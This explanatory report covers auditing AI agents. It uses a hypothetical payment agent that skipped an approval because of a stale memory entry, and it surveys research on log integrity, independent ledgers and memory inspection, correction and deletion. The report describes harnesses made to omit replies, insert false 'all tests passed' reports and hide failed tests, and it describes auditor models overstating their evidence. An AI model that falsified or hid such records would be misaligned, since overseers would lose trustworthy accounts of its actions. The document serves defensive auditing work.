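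Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, places separate recorders where agents call models, use tools, send messages, write to memory and delegate work. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel. If the payment channel has entries 56 and 58 but no 57, an auditor knows that an entry is missing. This works only if the missing event was numbered. *HANSARD* acknowledges that actions outside the recorded channels leave no gap.

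### Why an agent's own records cannot prove full compliance

Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit on what an auditor can conclude from incomplete records. Suppose the firm claims that the payment agent had a second approval for every Norden payment of €5,000 or more on 13 March, the day after the gateway loaded version 4. The harness log contains two such payments, A and B, and both have approvals. At least two histories are possible:

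| | What happened | What the log contains | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | Payments A and B, both approved | A and B | Yes |
| History 2 | Payments A and B, both approved, and payment C, not approved | A and B | No |

An auditor who has only the log sees the same thing in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. "True" would be wrong in history 2, and "false" would be wrong in history 1. A rule that is never wrong must therefore return "undecidable".

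The same argument gives a general result. If the agent could have taken one more forbidden action, whatever it had already done, without changing any independent record the auditor reads, then no rule that avoids wrong answers can ever confirm full compliance. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints of the agent's own log don't help, because payment C would change none of the signed entries and the checkpoint would cover the same two payments.

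The proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave out an action but never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through their systems, and the audited party can't alter or forge these writers' records. Any approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

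The assumption that agents never invent actions is unrealistic, but the limit on proving compliance doesn't depend on it, because a harness that could also invent entries would give the auditor more histories to consider. The assumption matters when the auditor wants to refute a claim. Zhao and colleagues show that one payment is enough to refute the claim if a complete, independent log of approvals contains no approval for that payment. If the payment appears only in the harness log, and the harness may have invented it, the refutation fails.

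Independence is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues count a gateway run by another team in the same firm as an independent writer. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor, who wants to know whether the payments team broke a rule. But Norden could reasonably see the firm as a single party and accept only the bank's record.

A sceptic might also object that auditors rarely demand certainty. If the firm had put several hundred test payments through the harness and found an entry for every one, an auditor could reasonably think an accidental omission unlikely. The proof doesn't rule out this judgement, and Zhao and colleagues say they don't address sampling. But the test payments would be poor evidence against deliberate omission, since a harness that hides certain payments might record all the others correctly.

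A bank statement would show payment C, so the two histories would no longer leave the same records. If the statement and the approval log were both complete, the firm could confirm the claim for the first time by matching every payment on the statement to an approval.

An independent record may also reveal a discrepancy that it can't explain. Zhao and colleagues describe a constructed example in which a signed, chained log passes every check and contains three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that wasn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway record proves that the log doesn't account for all the emails, but it doesn't identify who sent the fourth.

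### What readers can tell from a harness log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a harness's own hash chain, or a careful reader, could expose a false log. They had already found that none of sixteen agent frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check. Fourteen of the sixteen kept no durable session record, or rewrote or deleted theirs in normal operation. The other two only added to theirs, and one of them also calculated a checksum over it. None of the sixteen compared its record with one from a second writer. The survey covered only frameworks with public source code, so commercial products may differ.

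In one test, researchers gave the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own log and then made it record falsehoods. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a passage in which the model appeared to report that all the tests had passed. The chain predictably passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness calculated the hashes from the false text. A valid chain therefore does not prove that a log is true.

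Harnesses can also write misleading logs when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and asks for another, but its log omits both the rejected reply and the rejection. This or a similar kind of rejection occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. Of the 365 unaltered logs that the study checked, 33 looked complete but would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

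To test whether readers could detect alterations, the researchers made one change to each of 115 logs. They removed a passage, rewrote one or added something that never happened. They refined the changes until a model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could not reliably tell which was which. Three language models and a panel of people then read the logs one at a time. Three people on the panel judged each log, and the majority decided the panel's verdict.

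| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Panel of people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many logs overall. Claude best balanced detection against false alarms, though even its 5 percent false-alarm rate would be a problem where tampering is rare. If 10 of a firm's 1,000 logs had been altered, Claude would find about 5 of them and also flag about 50 clean ones, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be right.

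These rates apply to careful alterations and would probably be higher for crude ones. The refinement relied on a model from the same vendor as Claude. A DeepSeek model repeated the side-by-side test and identified the altered copy in 61 percent of pairs, somewhat better than chance, so the alterations still contained a few clues. Newer models might do better, but they would still face the obstacle Zhao and colleagues describe whenever a false log reads exactly like a true one.

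Both models detected added text more often than missing text. Claude flagged 66 percent of the logs with an addition and 39 percent of those with a removal, while DeepSeek flagged 80 and 22 percent. The researchers also asked both models directly whether the logs from the aider test were faithful. Claude doubted all 14 logs with the invented passage, but it doubted logs with a missing reply only slightly more often than unaltered ones (7 of 14 compared with 5 of 13). When asked only to describe what happened, Claude quoted the invented passage as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

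The models also overstated the strength of their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label them as "corroborated" if they rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude labeled 87 percent of its citations as corroborated, but only 69 percent qualified under a mechanical rule. DeepSeek labeled 94 percent and 48 percent qualified, while Gemini labeled 96 percent and 41 percent qualified. The rule was generous, since it counted any tool output in the harness's log as corroboration. A firm that asks a language model to audit the Norden payment should therefore check for itself which system wrote each passage the model relies on.

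### Comparing the log with an independent record

Dai and colleagues next gave the auditor a second record, which they call a ledger. A program between the harness and the model saves every request and reply, and another records the processes the agent starts and the files it changes. The method assumes that the harness controls neither program and can't write to the ledger. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest hash.

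Software compares the harness log with the ledger mechanically. It first divides the log into pieces, each of which is a passage of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. A piece that is in the ledger but not in the log is an omission, and a piece that is in the log but not in the ledger is an invention or a rewrite. The rules exempt a few kinds of text that the harness itself legitimately writes, such as a notice that it did not carry out an action.

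The firm could do the same with the payment agent's log and the bank statement. A payment that appears only on the statement would be an omission from the log, while one that appears only in the log might be invented or might have failed. If the log had €4,800 where the bank had €8,400, checking either record against the other would show a mismatch.

The comparison found the missing reply or invented passage in all 28 falsified aider runs, but this test was easy because the researchers knew what to look for. For a better test, they altered 115 logs from runs with a different model. They had not used these logs to develop their rules, and the software read each one without access to the original. It reported 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 inventions.

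The false alarms in this test are harder to assess because the researchers added exemptions after reading some of the logs. The software flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs when it used only the exemptions named beforehand, and one after the additions. Most of the 37 had a harmless cause. The harness had saved the output of the run's last tool call but never sent it back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic contained no copy. The researchers had anticipated this for one log format and then found it in two more. An auditor who meets an unfamiliar format might likewise see false alarms on about a third of the clean logs at first.

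To remove this doubt, the researchers fixed all their rules and exemptions before running three harnesses with a model from a third vendor. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added text flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The check for missing text flagged 15 of them because SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls. On two more harnesses, tested later under the same rules, the software reported 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean logs.

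The check raised no false alarms in 84 logs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent. It was capable of flagging mismatches, since it flagged every clean log that the researchers compared with the ledger from a different run. In a separate adversarial test, a model that knew the rules initially got some false entries past the comparison, and the researchers then fixed the weakness it had found.

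Giving the ledger to a language model did not produce a comparable benefit. On the main set of runs, the models identified the fault about as often with it as without it. The researchers didn't ask models that had the ledger to look for alterations, so the study can't show whether they would have found more. The results suggest that firms should leave the matching to ordinary software and have people examine the mismatches.

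### Limits of the independent record

The runs covered fourteen coding tasks, five harnesses and one operator, and each lasted at most seven minutes. Coding suits this method because the model's messages, the processes and the files all pass through a computer that the researchers control. An agent that pays invoices may work for weeks and depend on services that the firm can't monitor from inside. The detection rates may not hold for such an agent, but the reason for using a second writer still applies.

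The ledger's ability to expose false entries also depends on where it collects its data. If a harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its log, a record of model traffic will contain that information too. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness change the output of a failed test to that of a successful one before the model saw it. The model traffic matched the false log. The other half of the ledger had recorded the test program's own failure signal, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. But this half of the ledger records only whether a program succeeded or failed, so it would miss falsified details in the program's output.

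The firm would have a similar problem if the payment agent's harness gave the model a false statement that a manager had approved the Norden invoice. A complete record of the model's inputs and outputs would preserve that statement, and only the approval system could show that no manager had approved the invoice.

The ledger's reliability also depends on the honesty of whoever runs it. In the 84 runs with the third vendor's model, the researchers made sure that the harness could not write to the ledger and could reach the network only through the logging program. But the operator owned the database and could have disabled these protections and rewritten the ledger. The researchers therefore compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every call matched exactly. This check covered only one provider and only the model traffic. Dai and colleagues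 concede that without such an outside copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

For the Norden payment, the bank's statement or a receipt signed by the bank could serve as the outside copy. Neither would cover memory entry M-17, which only the firm's own systems handled.

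## Inspecting what an agent remembers

Without an outside record of M-17, the firm has to examine its memory store and whatever its software recorded about that store. How much it can learn depends on where the memory is stored and how the software turned a conversation into an entry.

### Where memory sits

The simplest form of memory is a text file. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a file called CLAUDE.md, which developers can edit by hand or with the agent's help, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *MemoSync*, their paper on a tool for inspecting such agents' memory. If the harness puts the whole file into the model's input at every turn, anyone with the right version of the file can tell what the model received from it.

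Larger stores usually keep separate entries in a database and select a few for each task. Many use a vector store, which represents each entry as a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can find an entry about approval limits even if the task mentions only "sign-off". Some systems also condense many conversations into a one-paragraph summary. M-17 could therefore exist as a database row, an embedding and half a sentence in a summary, all at the same time.

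Infantado and Leroux (2026), in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*, treat a memory entry's text and metadata as the authoritative record, and embeddings, search indexes and summaries made for retrieval as derived copies that software can delete and rebuild. An inspector should start with the authoritative entry but also check the summaries, because the agent may have received only a summary. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in January 2027.

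### From a conversation to an action

*Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes how a commercial system from Personize.ai, which Taheri is affiliated with, extracts and saves facts from text. The software first removes personal data and secrets from the text and cuts it into overlapping chunks. A language model then extracts short, self-contained facts from each chunk, along with values for predefined fields such as the size of a deal. After a second scan for sensitive data, the software merges duplicates, calculates an embedding for each fact, attaches details of its origin and saves it.

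Extraction changes the wording and can change the meaning. If a finance manager wrote "Under €10,000 you don't need me to sign" in a conversation about Norden, the model would have to add the supplier's name and replace "me" to make the sentence self-contained. The result could be M-17. But the manager may have meant all suppliers, or only the invoice under discussion.

The check for duplicates can also discard an updated fact. Before saving a fact, Taheri's system compares its embedding with those in the store. By default, it discards the new fact if the similarity exceeds 0.92 on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. Suppose the purchasing agent had read about the new limit on 10 March and produced the fact "Norden invoices under €5,000 need no second approval". This differs from M-17 by one number, so the similarity might well exceed the threshold. The software would then keep the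 old limit and discard the new one. Unless the software logged the discarded fact, an inspector would see no sign that the agent had learned of the change.

When the Norden invoice arrives on 12 March, software of this kind turns the task into a query and searches the entries about Norden for ones with similar embeddings. A language model may judge whether the results are sufficient and write follow-up queries. The software merges the results, and the harness adds them to the input of the purchasing agent's model, which uses that input to write the handoff message to the payment agent. M-17 can affect the payment only if it gets through all these steps, or if the agent had already copied its content somewhere else.

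### What an inspectable entry contains

To inspect M-17, the firm needs more than the sentence. The table below assumes the entry came from a finance manager's message on 3 February, when version 3 of the spending policy was in force. The fields largely follow Infantado and Leroux's model.

| Field | M-17 | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Norden invoices under €10,000 need no second approval" | The exact wording available to the agent |
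| Sources | The finance manager's message; version 3 of S-2 | Whether the sources support the text |
| Writer | The purchasing agent, acting for the employee whose invoices it handled | Who or what produced the wording |
| Time written | 3 February, 14:20 | Which events came before and after |
| Period of validity | From 3 February; no end date | Whether the entry applied on 12 March |
| Scope | Norden invoices; purchasing agent only | Who may use it, and for what |
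| Status | Active; unverified | Whether searches return it, and whether anyone has reviewed it |
| Version | 1 | Whether the text has changed |
| Derived from | The message; no earlier entry | How many times software has rewritten it |

The missing end date shows only that nobody recorded one. Even a recorded date might not have helped, because in Infantado and Leroux's model an entry keeps its status after its end date passes. A person or program has to mark it as superseded or archived, or the search has to exclude entries whose end date has passed.

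The model also records separately whether an entry is in use and whether anyone has checked it. A reviewer who found the manager's message could change M-17 from "unverified" to "corroborated", but this would mean only that evidence exists for the entry, which could still be wrong. Every such change creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. If someone corrected the limit on 13 March, version 1 would still show what the store had contained the day before.

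Taheri's system keeps further details about the extraction, including a hash of the source text, the model that extracted the fact and the position of the chunk. An inspector can use these to find the original passage and confirm that it has not changed. The system also records whether it redacted anything, which could explain a missing name or amount.

The "derived from" field matters because memory software may rewrite entries repeatedly as it merges and condenses them. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) followed entries through several rounds of rewriting. When the model Gemma rewrote them, the error rate for when something happened rose from 8 percent at extraction to 70 percent by the fourth round. The error rate for whether something was planned, uncertain or already done rose from 16 to 78 percent. With another model, Qwen, both rates exceeded 90 percent. The settings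 of the models writing the entries and the sets of entries also differed between rounds, so rewriting alone may not explain the whole increase. Still, an inspector who finds that M-17 is a summary of a summary should go back to the manager's message.

A broader list of what to look for comes from Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with lasting memory. They describe each stored item by six properties:

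- **Authority:** what permits the item to influence an action.
- **Scope:** which users, tasks, tools or periods it applies to.
- **Mutability:** whether anyone can revise, replace or lock it.
- **Provenance:** which source, time and changes produced it.
- **Recoverability:** whether the firm can undo the decisions that followed from it.
- **Actionability:** whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act.

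The table for M-17 has no field for authority or actionability. M-17 reads like a policy but is only an agent's paraphrase of one. If the store had labelled the entry as a paraphrase with no authority over payments, the harness could have used it to find the spending policy and then applied the current text.

### Whether the sources support the entry

A memory entry can be correct but cite too few sources, or it can cite real sources and misrepresent them. Liu and Zhao designed an audit method, DerivAudit, to distinguish these cases. They applied it to 400 entries that language models had written from long conversations, half from each of two public collections, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium.

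Two instances of a language model independently judged each entry against the passages its writer had cited, and then against a wider set with up to twelve more passages from earlier in the conversation, chosen by keyword search. Neither instance was told which passages the writer had cited, and another instance settled disagreements. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 96 percent of the labels.

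The method breaks an entry into everything that has to be true for the whole to be true, including the connections between facts:

*Y*(*m*, *E*) = 1 if the evidence *E* supports every item in *O*(*m*), and 0 otherwise

Here *m* is the entry and *O*(*m*) is the list of its claims, relations and qualifications. For M-17, the list would include the €10,000 limit, the exemption from a second approval below that limit, and the rule's application to Norden. A message that mentioned both the limit and Norden would not be enough if the limit applied only to office supplies.

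The citations alone did not sufficiently support 42.5 percent of the LoCoMo entries and 51 percent of the HaluMem-Medium entries. The wider history supplied the missing support for 112 of these 187 entries (about 60 percent), so an inspector who checked only the citations would have wrongly suspected them. However, 17 percent of all LoCoMo entries and about 21 percent of all HaluMem-Medium entries remained unsupported, although the search could have missed passages that supported them.

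An entry can be unsupported even when all its parts come from the conversation. In one case, a man named Tim said he was learning the violin and had been playing the piano again for about four months. The agent stored that he had been learning the violin for about four months. The cited passages seemed to support the entry, and only the wider history showed the mistake. Another entry recorded a woman's hope of founding a sports academy as a project already under way, and listed her generally supportive social circle as supporters of that project. M-17 could have resulted from a similar mistake if the manager had mentioned a €10,000 limit for one supplier and then started discussing Norden.

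A firm might ask a language model to check entries before saving them. Liu and Zhao tested this with three models on the 391 entries with a settled label, 313 supported and 78 not. Each model judged the entries with the citations alone, with the wider history, and with the wider history plus a list of everything the entry claimed.

| Checking model | Material given | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries admitted |
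|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen | Wider history and list of claims | 77% | 91% |
| Gemma | Citations | 67% | 84% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 77% | 97% |
| Gemma | Wider history and list of claims | 59% | 94% |
| Llama | Citations | 83% | 95% |
| Llama | Wider history | 90% | 97% |
| Llama | Wider history and list of claims | 88% | 97% |

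The models rarely rejected a good entry, but they admitted most of the bad ones in every setting. The wider history helped them admit good entries that had poor citations. Gemma admitted 58 percent of these 112 entries with the citations alone and 96 percent with the wider history. But Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported entries when given it. There were only 78 unsupported entries, so some of the differences may be due to chance, including the drop in Qwen's admission rate from 85 to 77 percent.

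Another experiment suggests why the models missed so many errors. Liu and Zhao built false entries from plausible facts scattered through a conversation. When Qwen judged each entry as a whole, it accepted 88 percent of them, but only 10 percent after the researchers replaced the plausible facts with unrelated text of the same length. Qwen apparently relied too heavily on the presence of the individual facts, rather than on whether the conversation connected them.

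Asking a model to check more statements can also make it reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao added four more true statements to the list for entries that were already valid, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93 to 3 percent, Llama's from 97 to 36 percent, and Qwen's only from 99 to 98 percent. All three are mid-sized models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, a firm should not mark M-17 as corroborated merely because a model approved it. It should keep the relevant passages so that a person can read them.

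### What the agent retrieved on 12 March

A complete and well-supported entry shows what the store contains now. The firm also needs to know whether M-17 was in the store and reached the purchasing agent on 12 March, and whether it changed what the agent did, but today's entry cannot show either.

If the store keeps a timestamped copy of every version of each entry, the firm can establish that M-17 contained the €10,000 limit at 10:02 that morning. A snapshot, a saved copy of the whole store at one moment, can show what every entry contained at that moment. With either kind of record, the firm still has to trust that nobody altered the saved copies, and it cannot tell from them whether the agent retrieved M-17.

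For that, the firm needs a log written at the time of each retrieval. Infantado and Leroux's model requires a record of every change to an entry, but of a read only "if policy requires audit". A store could therefore follow the model and record every change to M-17 without recording that any agent read it.

Repeating the search on a snapshot of the store is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent retrieved. The results depend on the query, which a language model may have written, and on the embeddings and index in use at the time. Rebuilding the index can change the results even if no entry has a new version. If entry M-17 is missing from the snapshot, the agent did not retrieve it from the store, but finding it there doesn't prove that the agent retrieved it.

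A useful retrieval log would contain the query, the time, the task's correlation identifier, and the identifier and version of each entry returned. For the Norden invoice, it might show that at 10:01 the query "Norden invoice approval" returned version 1 of M-17 and version 3 of another entry. It should also record which results reached the model's input, because software may drop some to save space. A saved copy of the input would contain M-17's sentence, but without an identifier an inspector might not know whether it came from memory, the conversation or another agent.

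### Whether the entry changed the action

M-17 may have been in the model's input without making any difference. To find out, the firm needs to run the model with and without M-17 and compare the results, as in the counterfactual test for the €10,000 remark.

Liu and Zhao used this method to measure how much memory affects answers. They gave a model a correct entry, a distorted entry or no entry, in the same position and with the same surrounding text, and then asked it questions. They calculated two effects:

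*effect of a wrong entry* = *P*(failure with distorted entry) − *P*(failure with correct entry)

*effect of a missing entry* = *P*(failure with no entry) − *P*(failure with correct entry)

*P* is the probability of a wrong or missing answer. A distorted entry raised *P* by 84 percentage points for Qwen, 92 for Llama and 93 for Gemma. Removing the entry raised it by 93 points for Qwen, 95 for Llama and more than 99 for Gemma. These effects are large partly because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the entry. An invoice task offers other sources of information, such as the policy, so the effect of M-17 could be much smaller.

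The firm could use the same three conditions in a test system where both agents run but no money moves. The following results are invented:

| Purchasing agent's memory | Runs in which the payment agent skipped the second approval |
|---|---|
| M-17 as stored | 46 of 50 |
| No entry about approval limits | 41 of 50 |
| M-17 with the limit corrected to €5,000 | 3 of 50 |

The third row shows that a correct entry would probably have prevented the payment, so the better explanation would be that the agents had no reliable way to learn the current limit and M-17 did not supply it. A firm that compared only the first two rows might conclude that memory had little to do with the payment, since the agents usually skipped the approval anyway.

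If a summary also contains the €10,000 limit, deleting M-17 may change nothing even though the agent relied on that limit. Liu and Zhao observed this effect when they removed evidence from the text that Qwen used to check entries. Removing a redundant passage never reversed Qwen's decision, but removing every passage that could support the entry usually did. The firm should therefore also do a set of runs with every copy of the limit removed.

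### Reviewing memory use after each turn

A firm will not run 150 tests for every payment. MemoSync, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built for coding agents, offers a cheaper review. Before the agent starts work, the developer sees which entries the tool proposes to supply and can add or remove some. While the agent works, it cites the entries it is using. Afterwards, the tool opens a separate branch of the conversation in which a model compares the whole exchange with the entries and gives each one a verdict:

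| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Violated | The agent did not follow the entry |
| Shaped | The entry changed what the agent did |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn required the entry |
| No visible effect | The review found no visible effect of the entry |

The tool marks a verdict as "self-reported" if it rests on the agent's own citations and as "audit-found" if it comes from the later review. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an entry requires the agent to write prices in whole cents. The agent charges a test order of $12.50 as "12.5" instead of "1250" and does not mention the rule. The review marks the entry as violated and shows the developer where the error occurred.

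A "shaped" verdict is weaker evidence than a comparison run, because the reviewing model only reads the record of what happened. If the purchasing agent relied on M-17 without mentioning it, the review might find no visible effect. If the agent quoted M-17 but would have skipped the approval anyway, the verdict might still be "shaped".

The verdicts also concern the agent's memory, not the firm's policy. An agent that requested a second approval for the €8,400 invoice, as version 4 of the policy required, might receive a "violated" verdict for M-17. The firm would need to check the policy before treating that verdict as evidence of a fault.

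Zhang and colleagues tested the whole tool with 132 people, who each used a coding agent to build two small web applications. A third of the participants used MemoSync. Another third had automatic memory, which they could view only as a summary, and the rest shared an editable text file with the agent.

| Measure | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted stored | 88% | 78% | 66% |
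| Accuracy of the person's beliefs about stored content | 94% | 87% | 76% |
| Average gap between believed and actual use of entries, on a five-point scale | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Score on the programming tasks | 60% | 48% | 51% |

People with the text file could read all of it, yet they had the least accurate beliefs about what the agent remembered. Over the four sessions, they inspected their agent's memory about 9 times on average, compared with 70 times for people using MemoSync, who did not report a heavier workload. The difference suggests that people inspect memory more when the tool presents the relevant entries during the work than when they have to look for them in a file.

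The accuracy measure has a weakness because the questionnaire asked only about entries that were in the store. A person who always answered that the agent remembered them perfectly would have scored 100 percent. The gap between believed and actual use is more informative. A language model rated the actual use, and its ratings matched the researchers' agreed labels on 97.5 percent of 200 sampled entries. The study tested all of MemoSync's features together, so it cannot show how much the verdicts contributed, and it did not measure how often the verdicts were right.

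Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One wrote a paper while the agent worked, and returned to find that the review had flagged an entry the agent had not followed. The developer said the deviation would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Several developers wanted fewer requests for confirmation, particularly for simple instructions.

### What current products and research offer

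Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed twelve developers who regularly used coding agents, and reviewed their conversation logs, configuration files and stored memories with them. The developers could often open the memory store, but nine said they could not see which entries the agent had selected for a particular turn. Seven had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, which gave them only the agent's own account. Eleven could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular entry.

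One developer opened the memory list in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar limit for configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, which show the stored instructions but not which ones the agent applied. The interviews covered what developers saw on their own screens. Company administrators may have access to other logs, and the products may have changed since the interviews.

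Researchers have also paid more attention to storing and finding memories than to auditing them. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of memory they covered. They counted 269 that dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 88 with auditing, about a fifth of the total. Only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions that relied on a bad entry. In a blind check of 236 works, a second coder's stage labels had an overall agreement of 0.82 with the originals.

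Ding and colleagues caution that their collection is not exhaustive. But they searched specifically for work on auditing and control, so the imbalance probably does not come from neglecting those subjects. They also note that an auditor cannot reconstruct how an entry led to an action unless the software recorded the entry's origin and its connection to that action. Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluated the complete chain of provenance.

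A firm can run a small trial to find out what its own product records. An employee could store a harmless instruction, such as an unusual format for invoice references, and give the agent a task that calls for it. The employee could then change the instruction and repeat the task. An administrator with only the logs should be able to identify which version the agent retrieved each time. If the administrator can't, the firm could not do so for M-17 either.

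## Correcting and deleting what an agent remembers

Suppose that on 13 March the firm finds M-17 still in the purchasing agent's memory with the old €10,000 limit. Correcting M-17 alone would leave the old limit in two other entries. M-23, a summary of the purchasing agent's dealings with Norden, repeats it, and so does P-4, which the payment agent wrote in its own memory after a handoff in February. The firm has to stop both agents from using the old limit while preserving the evidence of what they remembered on 12 March.

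### Correcting M-17 step by step

The procedure below combines the entry states in Infantado and Leroux's model with a repair method from *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which takes all affected entries out of use before repairing any of them.

1. Find the entry. The retrieval log for 12 March gives M-17's identifier and version. Without such a log, someone has to search the store for the limit and the supplier's name.
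2. Suspend it. An administrator marks M-17 as "disputed", and ordinary searches stop returning it. Infantado and Leroux require every such change to name the person who made it and the rule that allowed it.
3. Trace what came from it. The "derived from" links lead from M-17 to M-23. They do not lead to P-4, because the payment agent recorded its source only as "message from purchasing agent". A search of both stores for similar text finds P-4, and the administrator suspends both entries.
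4. Write a superseding version. Version 2 of M-17 reads "Norden invoices under €5,000 need no second approval", cites version 4 of the spending policy, and is valid from 10 March, 09:00. Version 1 stays in the history.
5. Repair or remove the derived entries. Software rebuilds M-23 from version 2 and the summary's other sources. The firm removes P-4, since M-17 was meant for the purchasing agent only.
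6. Test the agents' behaviour. In a test system, the agents should request a second approval for an €8,400 Norden invoice. They should still pay a €3,000 invoice without one, which shows that the repair has not removed information they need.
7. List the actions taken while the entry was active. The retrieval logs from 3 February to 13 March show each task in which M-17, M-23 or P-4 reached a model. Actions before 10 March relied on the limit then in force, so the firm can review the later ones first.

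Suspending all the affected entries first leaves agents without them until the repair is finished. In Zhao, Dai and colleagues' tests, skipping the suspension cut the repair time by about half, but agents could still use every affected entry during the repair.

The duplicate check described earlier may also discard the new version. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, reports such a fault in MemClaw, a shared-memory service in live use. MemClaw's duplicate check could reject a contradictory entry before the software that handles contradictions superseded the old one. The firm should therefore read M-17 back from the store after writing version 2.

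### What each method preserves for an audit

Superseding is one of four ways to correct an entry, and each leaves an auditor with different evidence.

| Method | What remains | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | The €5,000 limit | The text the agent could have read on 12 March |
| Superseding | Both versions, with their dates and writers | Nothing, but the old text stays in the store |
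| Deletion | At most a marker that an entry existed | The wording, and possibly its sources |
| Rollback to a snapshot | The store as it was on the snapshot's date | Everything stored since then, unless the firm saves a copy first |

Superseding works only if the record shows both when a version's content was valid and when the service saved it. The €10,000 limit stopped applying on 10 March, but the firm did not enter the change until 13 March. An auditor who saw only the end of the validity period might conclude that M-17 could not have influenced the payment on 12 March. Infantado and Leroux therefore record the validity period and the save time separately.

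In their model, deletion leaves a tombstone, a final version containing only the metadata the firm's policy permits. The tombstone could include a hash of the deleted text, so an auditor could later check whether a surviving copy is genuine. But M-17 is so short that someone could hash likely sentences with different limits until one matched, and so recover the deleted text. A firm that must remove the content completely, for example under a legal duty to erase personal data, should not keep the hash.

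Deletion is also a poor way to correct a rule that agents still need. In the constructed test described earlier, agents with no entry about approval limits skipped the second approval almost as often as agents with the old limit.

Rollback is useful when a fault has damaged many entries at once, but it is poorly suited to correcting a single entry because it reverts the whole store. A snapshot from 9 March would still contain M-17, so the firm would have to go back to 2 February and lose more than five weeks of correct entries about all its suppliers. Rollback could also bring back entries that someone had properly deleted since the snapshot.

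### Why rolling back memory does not undo a payment

Changing the firm's memory store does not recover the €8,400 from Norden. To reverse the payment, the firm would have to ask Norden for a refund. If the firm owes the money anyway, a manager could instead review the payment and record a late approval, showing the date it was actually given. Either way, the firm should add a new record and leave the original payment record unchanged.

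Ding and colleagues count 27 works on rollback in their survey, but this total combines three operations: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect outside the system. They think the total probably overstates how many works address outside effects, which are the hardest to undo. None of the pre-2025 works they classified offered any kind of rollback, and only 9.5 percent of those from 2026 did. They found no work that reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

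A careless rollback can cause a second payment. If the firm restores both agents to 09:00 on 12 March, they have no memory of paying Norden and may process the invoice again. Ding and colleagues describe research showing that an agent may word its request slightly differently after a restore, so the receiving service treats it as new. The agent may also reuse an approval that was valid for only one payment. The firm should keep its list of completed payments and used approvals outside the snapshot, and have the harness return the recorded result when an agent repeats a request.

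### Where deleted content survives

Deleting an entry from the search index keeps searches from finding it, but its contents can remain elsewhere. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing agent memory, explains why. When a model writes new entries, memory software shows it the existing ones, so details pass from entry to entry without the store recording the connection. Deleted rows can stay in unused parts of the database file, deleted embeddings can stay in index files, and backups keep copies of both. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory package, copies the old text of a deleted entry into a history table. That copy would help an auditor investigating M-17, but a person who had asked the firm to forget something might not expect the firm to still have it.

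A cache may also hold an answer computed before the deletion, and another agent may have saved the content under a different identifier, as the payment agent did with P-4. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) sets out a range of deletion methods to compare. The weakest removes the raw text but leaves the embeddings and summaries unchanged. A more thorough method replaces the content at every level and recalculates the embeddings.

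Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured what survives deletion by comparing pairs of otherwise identical agents. The researchers gave one agent an invented secret and then deleted the original record. The other agent never received the secret. A single question recovered the secret from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the second, so the recovered secrets must have come from the original exposure rather than lucky guesses. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, but the leak came from information the memory system kept, which a stronger model would not remove.

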